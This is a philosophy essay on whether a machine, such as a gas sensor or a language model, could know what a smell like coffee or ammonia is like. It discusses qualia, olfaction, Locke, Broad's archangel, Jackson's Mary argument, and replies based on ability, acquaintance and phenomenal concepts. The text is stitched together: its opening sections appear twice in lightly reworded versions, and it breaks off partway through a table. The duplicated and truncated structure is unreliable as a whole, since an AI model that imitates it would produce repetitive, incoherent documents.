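# Could a Machine Experience a Sensation, Such as Smell, That It Was Not Built to Receive?

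## What the question asks

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anyone can know a sensation without having had it, mostly using examples of blind people, deaf people and imaginary beings. The question is less remote now because several kinds of machine already deal with smells, in very different ways.

A person leans over a cup of coffee and smells it. A gas sensor next to the cup draws in the same air, and an attached program prints the label "coffee". A language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, has no contact with the air. But if someone asks it what coffee smells like, it will write a decent paragraph about roasted, bitter and faintly burnt notes.

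The person, the sensor and the language model all produce the word "coffee". The person does so because they experience a smell, and most people would hesitate to say that of the sensor or the language model. The question is whether they are right to hesitate, and whether they would still be right if the machine had better sensors or more internal processing.

### The felt quality of a smell

Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience a quale (plural qualia). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* defines the term using a phrase common in this literature, that there is "something it is like" to smell a skunk or run one's fingers over sandpaper. In this broad sense, qualia are whatever a person can notice about what an experience is like by attending to it. A sip of freshly brewed coffee is a standard example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. To know what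 it is like to smell coffee is to know that felt quality, as opposed to knowing what causes the smell or what people do when they notice it.

Some writers load the word with more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it for properties that are also nonphysical, beyond description and immune to error, and people who say they do not believe in qualia often have something like this in mind. Nothing below needs the heavier meaning. Someone who thinks that the smell of coffee is a physical event in a brain from start to finish can still ask whether a machine could have it. (Dennett and the other "illusionists" later went further and held that conscious experience only seems to exist. For them the person at the cup has no felt quality either, so there is nothing of that sort for the machine to miss.)

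A modality is a kind of sense, such as smell, sight or touch. A receptor is the cell or device that first turns a stimulus into a signal. The light-sensitive cells of the eye are receptors, and so is the gas sensor by the cup.

### How people smell

Very few natural smells come from a single kind of molecule. Dikeçligil and Gottfried (2023), in *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, report about 50 compounds in the smell of popcorn and roughly 600 in that of chocolate. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives around 800 for a rose. Inhaled air carries the mixture to a patch of tissue high in the nose, where the molecules bind to proteins on the receptor cells. Humans have nearly 900 genes for such proteins, but only about 400 work, and each receptor cell makes just one type of protein. None of these types is specific to a smell such as coffee. Each molecule binds to several types, some more tightly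 than others, and each type binds several molecules. The brain therefore has to identify a smell by the combination of types that respond, much as a chord depends on which keys are played together.

The receptor cells send their fibres through small holes in the skull to the olfactory bulb, a structure under the front of the brain. In rodents, the fibres from all cells of one type meet at about two points in the bulb, but nobody yet knows how closely the human bulb follows this pattern. The signal then travels from the bulb to several regions at once, mainly the piriform cortex, the largest and best-studied of the brain's smell areas. It reaches the cortex after only two connections between nerve cells, and it can skip the thalamus, the relay through which the other senses pass.

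Somewhere along this route, hundreds of compounds become one smell. Dikeçligil and Gottfried point out that a person walking through the Grand Bazaar in Istanbul can pick out a faint trace of roasted coffee among the spices and leather goods, and that how the system does this is mostly unknown. One researcher told BrainFacts much the same about how people recognise a banana. Because nobody can yet identify the stage at which a pattern of signals becomes a felt smell, nobody can say with confidence which stages a machine would have to copy.

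### The argument from sensory experience

The old argument is that no amount of intelligence or information can make up for a missing sense. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), Locke wrote that the mind can repeat and combine the simple ideas it gets from the senses but cannot create a new simple idea. He challenged anyone to "frame the idea of a scent he had never smelt", and said that if someone could, he would also grant that a blind man has ideas of colours. In 1925 C. D. Broad illustrated the argument with an archangel who knows all of chemistry but cannot predict the smell of ammonia, a case discussed in the next section.

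Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows.

1. To know what a sensation is like, one must have had that sensation or one close to it.
2. To have such a sensation, one needs the sensory capacity for it.
3. The machine lacks that sensory capacity.
4. So the machine cannot know what the sensation is like.

The argument is logically valid. If the machine lacks the capacity for the sensation, and nothing can have the sensation without that capacity, then the machine has never had the sensation or anything near it. If knowing what the sensation is like requires having had it, then the machine does not know what it is like. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps.

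Step 1 includes the words "or one close to it" because the claim would be too strong without them. Someone who has smelled thirty coffees has a fair idea of how the thirty-first will smell before opening the bag. Nobody knows how close the sensations must be. This does not matter for a machine with no sensations at all, but it might matter a good deal for one that had some sensations and lacked only this one.

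The philosopher David Lewis found a more serious loophole. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) set out the argument on behalf of his opponents, using Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, in place of coffee. People who have not tasted Vegemite do not know what it is like, and never will unless they taste it or, he added in parentheses, unless "the same experience, or counterfeit traces of it" arise in them by artificial means. If a surgeon could produce the experience directly in the brain, the patient would have the taste without tasting the spread, and step 2 would have to specify carefully what it requires. If the surgeon could instead plant a false memory trace, the patient would know what Vegemite is like without ever having had the experience, and step 1 as it stands would be false. Both cases are only possibilities, but they show that, even on its own terms,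 the argument ties the knowledge to a state of the person, and to the tongue or nose only as the usual means of producing that state.

The argument also supports only a limited "cannot" in step 4. A machine without a sense of smell cannot know the smell of coffee while it stays as it is, and the same is true of a person born without one. But a machine that lacks a capacity this year may acquire it next year.

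### What "capacity" may mean

The human route from coffee to smell has several stages, and "sensory capacity" could refer to any of them.

If it means the receptor, step 3 is clearly true of the language model, which has no receptors. It is less clearly true of the gas sensor, which turns airborne molecules into a signal but uses different materials. The weak point on this reading is step 2. A receptor cell's role ends once it has sent its signal, and it is hard to see why a signal from another source, arriving at the same place in the same pattern, would not work just as well.

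Suppose instead that the capacity is the pathway, meaning the nerves that run from the nose through the olfactory bulb to the cortex. No present machine has an olfactory bulb, so step 3 now holds for the gas sensor too. But the defender of the argument must explain what makes one bundle of nerves a pathway for smell and another a pathway for sound. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, asks why people experience some neural signals as colours and others as sounds, when the senses turn light, sound waves and chemicals into the same kind of signal. If the answer is where the nerves end, then what happens there seems to determine which sense the pathway serves.

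That leaves the later processing, meaning whatever the brain does with the pattern once it arrives. Step 2 is hard to deny here, because something has to make the difference between a pattern of signals and a smell. Step 3 is now the doubtful one, because we can no longer check it by looking for a nose. The right processing might be missing from a machine with superb sensors and, at least in principle, present in a machine with none.

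I suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between these readings.

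## What the question asks

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anyone can know a sensation without having had it, mostly using examples of blind people, deaf people and imaginary beings. The question is now less remote because several kinds of machine already deal with smells, in very different ways.

A person leans over a cup of coffee and smells it. A gas sensor next to the cup draws in the same air, and a program attached to the sensor prints the label "coffee". A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, has no contact with the air. But if someone asks it what coffee smells like, it will write a decent paragraph about roasted, bitter and faintly burnt notes.

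Each case ends with the word "coffee". The person arrived at the word by experiencing a smell, but most people would hesitate to say the same of the sensor or the language model. The question is whether they are right to hesitate, and whether they would still be right about a machine with better sensors or more processing of their signals.

### The felt quality of a smell

Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience a quale (plural qualia). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* defines the term using a phrase common in this literature: there is "something it is like" to smell a skunk or to run one's fingers over sandpaper. In this broad sense, qualia are whatever a person can notice about what an experience is like by attending to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a sip of freshly brewed coffee as one example. Someone who knows what it is like to smell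 coffee knows that felt quality, which is different from knowing what causes the smell or what people do when they notice it.

Some writers load the word with more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it for properties that are also nonphysical, beyond description and immune to error, and people who say they do not believe in qualia sometimes have something like this in mind. Nothing below needs the heavier meaning. Someone who thinks that the smell of coffee is a physical event in a brain from start to finish can still ask whether a machine could have it. (Dennett and other "illusionists" went further and held that conscious experience only seems to exist. For them the person at the cup has no felt quality either, so there is nothing of that sort for the machine to miss.)

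A modality is a kind of sense, such as smell, sight or touch. A receptor is the cell or device that first turns a stimulus into a signal. The light-sensitive cells of the eye are receptors, and so is the gas sensor by the cup.

### How people smell

Nearly all natural smells are mixtures of different molecules. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023) lists about 50 compounds for popcorn and roughly 600 for chocolate, and Quanta Magazine (2025) lists around 800 for a rose. Inhaled air carries the mixture to a patch of tissue high in the nose, where the molecules bind to proteins on the receptor cells. Humans have nearly 900 genes for these proteins, but only about 400 work, and each receptor cell makes just one type of protein. Each molecule binds to several types, more tightly to some than to others, and each type binds several molecules. No type responds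 only to coffee, so the brain has to identify the smell by the combination of types that respond.

The receptor cells send their fibres through small holes in the skull to the olfactory bulb, which lies under the front of the brain. In rodents, the fibres from all cells of one type meet at about two points in the bulb, but nobody yet knows how far the human bulb follows the same plan. From there the signal travels to several regions at once, with the densest connections going to the piriform cortex, the best-studied of the brain's smell areas. The signal reaches the cortex within two connections between nerve cells, and it need not pass through the thalamus, the usual relay for the other senses.

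Somewhere along this route, hundreds of compounds become one smell. As Dikeçligil and Gottfried point out, a person in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar can pick out a faint trace of roasted coffee among the spices and leather goods, but how the system does this is mostly unknown. One researcher told BrainFacts much the same about how people recognise a banana. Nobody yet knows at which stage a pattern of signals becomes a felt smell, so nobody can say with confidence which stages a machine would have to copy.

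### The argument from sensory experience

According to an old argument, no amount of cleverness or information can make up for a missing sense. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), Locke wrote that the mind can repeat and combine the simple ideas that the senses give it, but cannot make a new one. He challenged his readers to "frame the idea of a scent" they had never smelt, and promised that if anyone could, he would also grant that a blind man has ideas of colours. In 1925 C. D. Broad illustrated the argument with an imaginary archangel who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has unlimited mathematical skill but still cannot predict the smell of ammonia.

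Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows.

1. To know what a sensation is like, one must have had that sensation or one close to it.
2. To have such a sensation, one needs the sensory capacity for it.
3. The machine lacks that sensory capacity.
4. So the machine cannot know what the sensation is like.

The argument is valid. If the machine lacks the capacity for a sensation, and nothing can have the sensation without that capacity, then the machine has never had the sensation or anything near it. If knowing what the sensation is like requires having had it, the machine does not know what it is like. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps.

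The claim includes the words "or one close to it" because it would be too strong without them. Someone who has smelled thirty coffees has a fair idea of how the thirty-first will smell before opening the bag. No one knows how close the sensation has to be. This uncertainty does not matter for a machine with no sensations at all, but it might matter a good deal for one that had some sensations and lacked only this one.

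A version by the philosopher David Lewis has a more serious loophole. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he set out the argument on behalf of his opponents, using Vegemite, a yeast spread, in place of coffee. On this argument, people who have not tasted Vegemite do not know what it is like, and never will unless they taste it or, Lewis adds in parentheses, unless "the same experience, or counterfeit traces of it" arise in them by artificial means.

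That parenthesis contains two exceptions. If a surgeon could produce the experience directly in the brain, the patient would taste Vegemite without it touching the tongue, so step 2 should not require a working tongue. If the surgeon could instead plant a false memory trace, the patient would know what Vegemite is like without ever having had the experience, and step 1 as it stands would be false. These operations are only imagined, but they suggest that the knowledge depends on reaching a certain state, and that the tongue or the nose matters because it is the usual way to reach it.

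The argument also supports the "cannot" in step 4 only in a limited sense. It supports, at most, the claim that a machine cannot know the smell of coffee while it stays as it is, and the same goes for a person born without a sense of smell. A machine may later acquire a capacity it lacks now.

### What "capacity" may mean

The human route from coffee to smell has several stages, and "sensory capacity" could refer to any of them.

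Suppose it means the receptor. Step 3 is then clearly true of the language model, which has no receptors. It is less clearly true of the gas sensor, which, like a receptor, turns airborne molecules into a signal, but with different materials. Step 2 is the weak point on this reading. A receptor cell's role ends once it has sent its signal, and it is hard to see why a signal from another source would not work just as well if it arrived at the same place in the same pattern.

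The capacity could instead be the pathway, the nerves that run from the nose through the olfactory bulb to the cortex. A gas sensor has no olfactory bulb, so step 3 would then hold for it too. But the defender of the argument would have to explain what makes one bundle of nerves a pathway for smell and another a pathway for sound. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, asks why people experience some stimuli as colours and others as sounds when the sense organs turn light, sound waves and chemicals into a single neural code. If the answer is where the nerves end, then what happens there seems to explain the difference.

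That leaves the later processing, which is what the brain does with the pattern once it arrives. Step 2 is hard to deny here, because something has to make the difference between a pattern of signals and a smell, and there is no smell without it. Step 3 becomes the problem, because it can no longer be checked by seeing whether the machine has a nose. A machine with superb sensors might not process their signals in the relevant way, and one with no sensors might, at least in principle, still carry out the right processing.

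Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from switching between these readings. Step 2 is most convincing when "capacity" means the processing, while step 3 is most convincing when it means the receptor. The conclusion doesn't follow if the steps are read that way, because the machine lacks something other than what the sensation requires. Defining the capacity as "whatever it takes to have the sensation" doesn't help, because step 2 then becomes true by definition and step 3 becomes the unsupported claim that the machine cannot have the sensation, which was the point in dispute.

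### Machines without a sense of smell

The phrase "not built to receive" covers at least the four cases below.

| How the machine falls short | Example | Receptor for odours | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no chemical sensor | A robot with cameras and microphones | None | Nothing that concerns smell |
| It has a different sensor | A detector for carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell | Artificial, with a range unlike the nose's | Depends on the design |
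| It uses the signal only for labelling | The gas sensor by the coffee cup | Artificial | A program picks a label |
| It has only words about smell | A language model | None | The program relates descriptions to one another |

Humans cannot smell carbon monoxide, so if a machine with a carbon monoxide detector had sensations at all, some of them might be sensations that no human has. Asking whether the machine smells "as we do" would miss them.

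Intuitions conflict most over labelling, because the machine does respond to the right molecules, but so do many things that nobody thinks can smell in the full sense of the word. Single cells respond to chemicals. Some plants respond to chemicals in the air, and Rapaport asks why people do not say, except figuratively, that these plants smell things. He also points to "blind smell", in which an odour seems to influence a person who does not consciously experience it. If that is right, even a human nose and brain can take in an odour and use it without any felt quality.

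One proposal about what is missing comes from representationalism, a family of theories that explain how an experience feels by what it represents. In one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has a felt quality, roughly, if it carries information that is ready to directly affect beliefs and desires. On this view, plants feel nothing because they have no beliefs or desires, and the same would be true of a sensor whose signal ends in a printed label. The theory is controversial, but it offers one explanation of why producing a label might not be enough for sensation.

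In the early 1980s, Lewis described two devices that fit the last two rows of the table surprisingly well. One is a "smart data bank" that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and applies the template to later ones. He suggested that even if both were put in one case, like a clock radio, there would be no reason to expect the combined device to make a template from a description alone. Lewis meant this as a picture of human beings. Someone who has read everything about Vegemite but never tasted it has the description without the template. The picture also works for machines, but while a template lets a device recognise coffee, whether recognising coffee involves smelling it is a separate question.

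### Four questions in one

"Does the machine know the smell of coffee?" combines four questions, and evidence about one may not be evidence about another.

Knowing about the smell does not require smelling it. A person can learn which molecules cause it, which other smells people compare it to, and how it affects someone who has just woken up. Rapaport gives the example of infrared light. Nobody can see it, but a person with a detector can know when it is present.

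Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge it is to know what a smell is like. Lewis (1988) argued in *What Experience Teaches* that it is only an ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, not knowledge of a fact. Others think that a person who smells coffee for the first time learns a fact about it that no book contained. The disagreement affects what to test for in a machine, because its performance would show whether it had the abilities but might not show whether it knew a private fact.

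Having a smell is also different from having an idea of it. A baby may smell coffee and still grow up with no idea of it. A machine that smells coffee may or may not have the same smell as a human, and this is hard to establish, partly because humans differ. A small percentage of people find that cilantro tastes of soap, a difference that researchers have traced to variation in the genes for smell receptors. The comparison therefore depends on which human we choose. Rapaport sees no reason why a computer or robot could not have qualia, but he allows that they might differ from ours. A machine and a person could then agree on every label while the coffee smelled different to each of them.

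The last question is whether the machine has any experience at all. A machine with no experience cannot experience the smell of coffee, however good its sensors are, but a machine with some experience might still see and never smell anything. Much of the disagreement here is between two views. Functionalism holds that a mental state is fixed by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that computation alone does not supply. Their dispute over conscious machines comes up again with brains rebuilt in silicon, but the argument from sensory experience does not depend on settling it, because even a machine that everyone agreed was conscious might not know how coffee smells.

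## Broad's archangel, Jackson's Mary and the smell of ammonia

Step 1 of the argument from sensory experience is that knowing what a sensation is like takes experience. This needs a defence, because books can teach a great deal about smells. The usual defence is a thought experiment about someone who has learned everything books could teach. Broad's archangel is an early example. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published a better-known one in 1982, and most of the replies below are to him.

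### What the archangel can deduce

Broad (1925) discussed the smell of ammonia in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* while asking whether a compound's properties follow from the arrangement of its particles and a few general laws. If they do, someone with enough skill could work them out without seeing a sample, but nobody could work out an "emergent" property, even from complete knowledge of the parts. To keep human limits out of the question, Broad replaced the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and perceives atoms as easily as people see haystacks.

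Broad then considered a typical textbook description of ammonia. An electric discharge makes nitrogen and hydrogen combine into a gas that has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, dissolves readily in water and has a pungent, characteristic smell. If chemistry does reduce to the arrangement of particles, the archangel can deduce all of this except the smell. He can even predict how the gas will change the mucous membrane and olfactory nerves of a person who inhales it. But he cannot know that "a smell in general" will accompany those changes, or that it will be the smell of ammonia in particular.

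So the archangel cannot tell from the nerves that anybody smells anything, and even if he somehow knew that people smelled something, he could not tell which smell it was.

Broad inferred that laws connect arrangements of particles with smells, colours and temperatures, and that physics does not contain these laws. He did not think this made smells supernatural. We can discover such a law only after observing an instance of it, but it is then as useful for prediction as any other law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad* points out, the archangel supports only a negative conclusion, that a mental event is distinct from the events in the nerves. Someone who believed in an immaterial soul could accept that too. Broad needed further arguments for his own view, that mental properties arise in the nervous system once its processes become complex enough.

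### What telling can supply

Broad wrote that the archangel could not know about the smell "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". The exception for smelling it is easy to accept, but the one for being told is odd if information cannot make up for a missing sense.

It is odder still given a claim he made a few pages later. He wrote that people can conceive of a motion they have never witnessed, because they need only specify a direction and a velocity, but that nobody could form the concept of blue, or even of sky-blue, without having perceived an instance, however long they reflected on other colours. (David Hume was less strict, and allowed that a person might imagine one missing shade of blue.) If smells are like colours in this respect, it is hard to see what anyone could tell the archangel about them.

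I think the archangel can learn quite a lot about the smell of ammonia from being told about it. If a chemist tells him that ammonia has a smell, he learns that something accompanies the changes in the nerves, which he could not have deduced. If she adds that the smell is sharp, that people pull back from it and that some overripe cheeses have a trace of it, he can place it among other smells. He can now predict that the next person who sniffs the bottle will experience what people call the smell of ammonia. He needs only a name for the smell to do all this. But if Broad is right about concepts, the archangel uses the name much as someone uses the name of a person they have never met, so he can say true things about the smell but would not recognise it if he came across it.

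Telling therefore removes his ignorance that there is a smell, and leaves him ignorant of what it is like.

### Fred and Mary

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) also begins with a smell. Jackson wrote that nothing physical anyone could tell him captures the smell of a rose, so physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. He thought this argument was perfectly good but admitted that it would persuade only people who already accepted its premise, so he looked for premises that his opponents would find harder to reject.

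Jackson's first example is a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he isn't looking, he sorts them into the same two groups again. To Fred the two reds are as different as yellow and blue, and an examination shows that his visual system separates two bands of light that other people's do not. Jackson argued that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like.

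Jackson's Mary came next and is better remembered. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* puts the number of published papers about the Mary argument at more than a thousand. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people see red. The question is whether she learns anything when she leaves the room or someone gives her a colour television.

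Jackson thought it obvious that she does. The argument from there to the falsity of physicalism has more steps than it seems to have:

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about other people, including those who see red.
2. On her release, she comes to know what it is like to see red.
3. In coming to know this, she learns a fact about those people that she did not know before.
4. So some fact about them is not a physical fact, and physicalism is false.

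Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gave a numbered version that combines the middle two steps. It helps to separate them, because several replies accept that Mary comes to know what red is like but deny that she learns a new fact. The last step also needs support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, one of the argument's assumptions is that, if physicalism is true, the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience. A physicalist can accept that and still ask why Mary should be able to work out the facts that are necessitated.

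In 1986 Jackson clarified the argument in ways that people often overlook. He claimed only that Mary does not know what seeing red is like, however powerful her imagination, and not that she is unable to imagine it. Her ignorance is not a failure of reasoning either, since she will not say on seeing a tomato that she could have worked it out with more logic. And what she learns concerns other people. It is unsurprising that she learns about her own experience of red, because she had no such experience to learn about before. The problem for physicalism is that everyone outside the room had experiences with a feature that she had missed. Jackson also counted causal roles among the physical facts, so if the argument works at all, it works against functionalism too.

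In a version of the case about smell, a chemist has breathed filtered air all her life and has never smelled anything. She knows every physical fact about ammonia, noses and brains, and one day she opens a bottle of ammonia.

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that this kind of argument proves too much. If a believer in nonphysical qualia lectured Mary about them over the black-and-white television, she would still learn something on her release, so the argument seems to count against the lecturer's theory as well. Jackson answered that Mary could learn some things about qualia from the lectures, but not everything. For instance, she could learn that the quale people call "yellow" differs from the one they call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. In the same way, the chemist could learn from a lecture which smells people find close to ammonia and which they find far from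 it. Jackson can give this reply because he never held that every fact can be taught in a lecture. Physicalists seem more vulnerable to the argument, because physics and functionalist psychology can be taught over a black-and-white television.

Jackson also held in his 1982 paper that qualia may have no effect on the physical world. When a fist crosses the screen in a western and a head jerks back, the fist seems to move the head, but the projector produces both images. Similarly, the brain might cause both pain and the cry of "It hurts", without the pain causing the cry. If so, the experience of smelling ammonia plays no part in making the chemist say "so that is what it's like", and a machine could produce the same words whether or not it experienced a smell.

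### An ability rather than a fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agree that the chemist gains something when she opens the bottle, but they deny that she learns a fact. Lewis thought of information as something that rules out possibilities. Someone who learns that ammonia has three atoms of hydrogen, for example, can rule out its having two. In his view, opening the bottle rules out nothing, but it enables the chemist to recognise the smell when it returns, to imagine it, and to predict her own behaviour by imagining it. He remarked that someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In a later paper, Lewis also used the smell of a skunk as an example.

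An essay in The New Atlantis quotes his comparison with a locomotive. A person may recognise the C-38 by sight without being able to write down its geometry, and someone who knows the full geometry may fail to recognise it. Learning the geometry gives no practice in recognising the locomotive, and he said music students have to practise for the same reason. On this account, lectures about ammonia can't teach someone what it smells like, just as lectures about the violin can't teach someone to play it.

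The account fits smell well up to a point. Nobody expects to learn from a chemistry book how to pick out the right bottle blindfold. But it is easier to have one of the abilities without the other with smells than with colours. Many people recognise a smell at once but find it very hard to imagine. Nemirow's original version mentioned only the ability to imagine. Taken strictly, it implies that a chemist who could not imagine the smell five minutes later does not know what it is like even while she is smelling it, which seems wrong. Lewis's longer list of abilities avoids this result, because she can still recognise the smell. But if knowing what a smell is like is mainly a matter of recognising it, defenders of the theory need to explain why a sensor that recognises ammonia does not know what it smells like.

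Jackson had a different objection. In his example, Mary has once heard a lecture about scepticism, the worry that nobody can know what goes on in other minds. When she sees her first tomato, she decides that she now knows what other people's experiences are like. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether other people really have this experience or whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same as she goes back and forth, so she must be wondering about a fact rather than about her abilities.

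Smell makes this objection somewhat stronger, because people's receptors differ and the chemist has good reason to wonder whether her colleagues smell the same thing she does. A follower of Lewis could answer that she knows every physical fact about their noses and brains, so she can check whether the same thing happens in them when they sniff the bottle. If it does, nothing remains to wonder about. Jackson would say that she can still wonder, and I doubt that either could persuade the other. Jackson conceded that he had no proof that she acquires a fact as well as the abilities.

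Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, objects to the common reading of Lewis, on which knowing what an experience is like involves no knowledge of facts. He thinks the confusion comes from Lewis's use of the word "information". If Lewis meant only that the chemist rules out no new possibility, he could allow that she knows, in some sense, that ammonia smells like this.

### Unlabelled bottles

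Perhaps the chemist, who already knew all the facts about the smell, becomes acquainted with it rather than gaining a new fact or ability. Someone can likewise know many facts about a city without knowing the city. Earl Conee made this reply to Jackson in 1994. Wikipedia's *Knowledge argument* summarises his position: acquaintance means familiarity with a thing in the most direct way possible, and the most direct way to apprehend a felt quality is to experience it.

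Churchland had already used the distinction against Jackson, arguing that "know" changes its meaning during the argument. Mary knows about sensations by description before her release and knows them by acquaintance afterwards, so the argument doesn't show that there are two different things to know. Jackson answered that the kind of knowledge didn't matter, because he was asking whether Mary knew everything there was to know before her release.

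A variation by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, which The New Atlantis describes, helps to separate the two. Someone brings Mary toy blocks in random colours before she has seen anything else coloured. She is now acquainted with red, but since blocks have no standard colour, she may think the red one is what people call "blue". She learns which of her new experiences other people have when they look at the sky only when she sees it herself. Nida-Rümelin holds that Mary learns a new fact at this later stage, and that the knowledge argument needs only that.

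In the smell version, the chemist gets unlabelled bottles of ammonia, vinegar and clove oil instead of blocks. She sniffs all three and has three new experiences. She is now fully acquainted with the smell of ammonia, but if asked which bottle holds it, she may point to the vinegar. Most people would say that she has learned something. Many would hesitate to say that she knows what ammonia smells like, because she could not say which bottle held it.

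*What Acquaintance Teaches* distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, being acquainted with a thing and knowing an answer to "what is it like?", and holds that a person needs both. An infant who sniffs ammonia is acquainted with the smell but has no answer to the question. Once told about the smell, the archangel knows many answers but still hasn't smelled ammonia.

David Chalmers, a philosopher who rejects physicalism, raises the main objection to acquaintance. *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* reports his argument that acquaintance itself has elements that physics will not explain. The chemist's brain has many states with which she is not acquainted, so she needs more than a brain state to be acquainted with the smell. A physicalist has to explain the difference in purely physical terms. Some physicalists accept acquaintance anyway and expect an explanation to be found. Until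 then, nobody can say what a machine would need to be acquainted with its own states.

### A new concept of an old fact

According to all the replies so far, the chemist does not learn a fact. Brian Loar, a physicalist, accepted that she learns one in a sense, but held that she already knew the same fact in other terms.

Someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H2O, although these are the same fact. Loar thought that the chemist is in a similar position. Before she opens the bottle, she thinks of a brain state scientifically, as the state that ammonia produces in certain cells. After smelling the ammonia, she can also think of that state as "this smell". This second way uses a phenomenal concept, which, on this view, people gain only by having the experience. She then has two concepts of one physical state, and she could not have gained the phenomenal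 concept by reasoning with the scientific one.

This reply best explains the archangel's failure. He cannot deduce the smell because the conclusion would require a concept he lacks, and Broad himself held that nobody forms the concept of blue without perceiving it. The missing concept could explain the failure even if the smell were an entirely physical event. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers uses this point to divide physicalists into two camps. Lewis and Dennett deny any gap between knowing the physical truths and knowing the truths about experience. Loar accepts that gap in knowledge but denies that there is a corresponding gap in the world.

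Opponents answer that water is a poor comparison. People who did not know that water is H2O still picked it out by a property other than being H2O, such as being the wet stuff in rivers. If the chemist picks out her brain state by how it smells, then how it smells looks like a further property, and she learns a new fact after all. Loar replied that a phenomenal concept picks out its object directly, without going through another property. This reply is coherent, but its plausibility depends largely on whether thinking "this smell" seems to reveal something about the smell or merely to point at it, and people who try this report different things.

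A more radical objection is that there are no such concepts. In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) argues that no one needs to have an experience to have a concept of it. He relies on externalism, the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the person. People who cannot tell an elm from a beech still think about elms when they use the word, because other speakers know the difference. By the same reasoning, the chemist had the concept of the smell of ammonia while she was still breathing filtered air. She discussed the smell with her colleagues and wondered what it was like, and when she opens the bottle she may say, "so this is what I was wondering about". According to *Notes to Qualia* (Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill, 2019), Ball also argues that Mary could have concepts of experiences she has not had without any community of speakers around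 her.

Michael Tye, whom Chalmers groups with Loar, later developed similar doubts and appealed to acquaintance instead. If Ball and Tye are right, Broad was wrong about blue. Loar's explanation would also fail, because the chemist already had all the concepts she needed when she opened the bottle.

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter is willing to grant that people can borrow concepts of experience from their community. He argues that both the knowledge argument and Loar's kind of reply survive this with modest changes. One natural change would be to distinguish borrowing a concept from mastering it. The chemist in filtered air has the concept the way most people have the concept of an elm, and she masters it when she opens the bottle. Something about the smell has still changed for her, and whether "concept" is the right word for it seems less important than Ball's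 title suggests.

### Does she learn anything?

Daniel Dennett rejected the story at an earlier point. He thought that people say Mary learns something because they do not really imagine her knowing everything physical. They imagine her knowing a lot. In his own ending, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She notices at once that the colour is wrong for a banana, because she knows in full detail how blue and yellow things would each affect her nervous system. (He later added a robot, RoboMary, who belongs with the machines of a later section.)

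In the chemist's case, the trick would be to put vinegar in a bottle labelled "ammonia". If Dennett is right, she would sniff it and object that it isn't ammonia, because she already knew exactly how each substance would affect her, including the urge to pull back and the memories it would stir. She could also identify what was in the unlabelled bottles.

Dennett's ending is a fair point against anyone who thinks the original story settles the matter, but it leaves open how she spots the trick. She might sniff, notice how she reacts, and infer from her reactions which substance it must be. That would show that she can name the smell once she has it, but Dennett needs her to have known what it was like while the bottle was still closed. He thought that once all the reactions are accounted for, there is nothing left to know. The banana example makes the opposite assumption look less secure,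 but it doesn't establish his view.

Jackson eventually became a physicalist. His *Postscript on Qualia* compares deducing qualia from physical facts with deducing motion from positions. On the at-at theory, to move is just to be at different places at different times. Whether anyone can deduce all the facts about motion from facts about positions depends on whether this is the best candidate for motion in our world. Jackson came to think that the same holds for qualia. There may be possible worlds in which nobody could deduce how things look or smell from the physical facts, but in ours someone could in principle deduce the redness of red, "despite the manifest appearance to the contrary". *Mind and Illusion* treats the Mary story as a vivid way of putting a claim about what cannot be deduced, a claim that he no longer accepted.

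If the later Jackson is right, the archangel could have worked out the smell of ammonia, and Broad underestimated him. The obvious weakness of this position is that nobody has ever deduced what a smell is like from physical facts, or said what the last few lines of such a deduction would look like. Jackson accepted that appearances are against him. His change of mind is not a strong reason to reject his original Mary argument, since the arguments on both sides have not changed. According to The New Atlantis, however, apparently no academic has become a dualist because of the Mary argument in three and a half decades.

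I think it's true that a smell can't be deduced from physical facts, but this is a weak reason to infer that there are nonphysical facts. Loar's explanation may be wrong in its details, but it shows that someone could be unable to deduce a smell even if nothing about it were nonphysical.

### Failing to deduce a smell and being unable to have it

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows less about a being without a nose than people tend to assume, because all three characters who lack a sensation in these stories have a way of getting it.

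| Who lacks the sensation | What they know | Why they lack it | How they could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archangel | All of chemistry | He has never smelled ammonia | Smell it |
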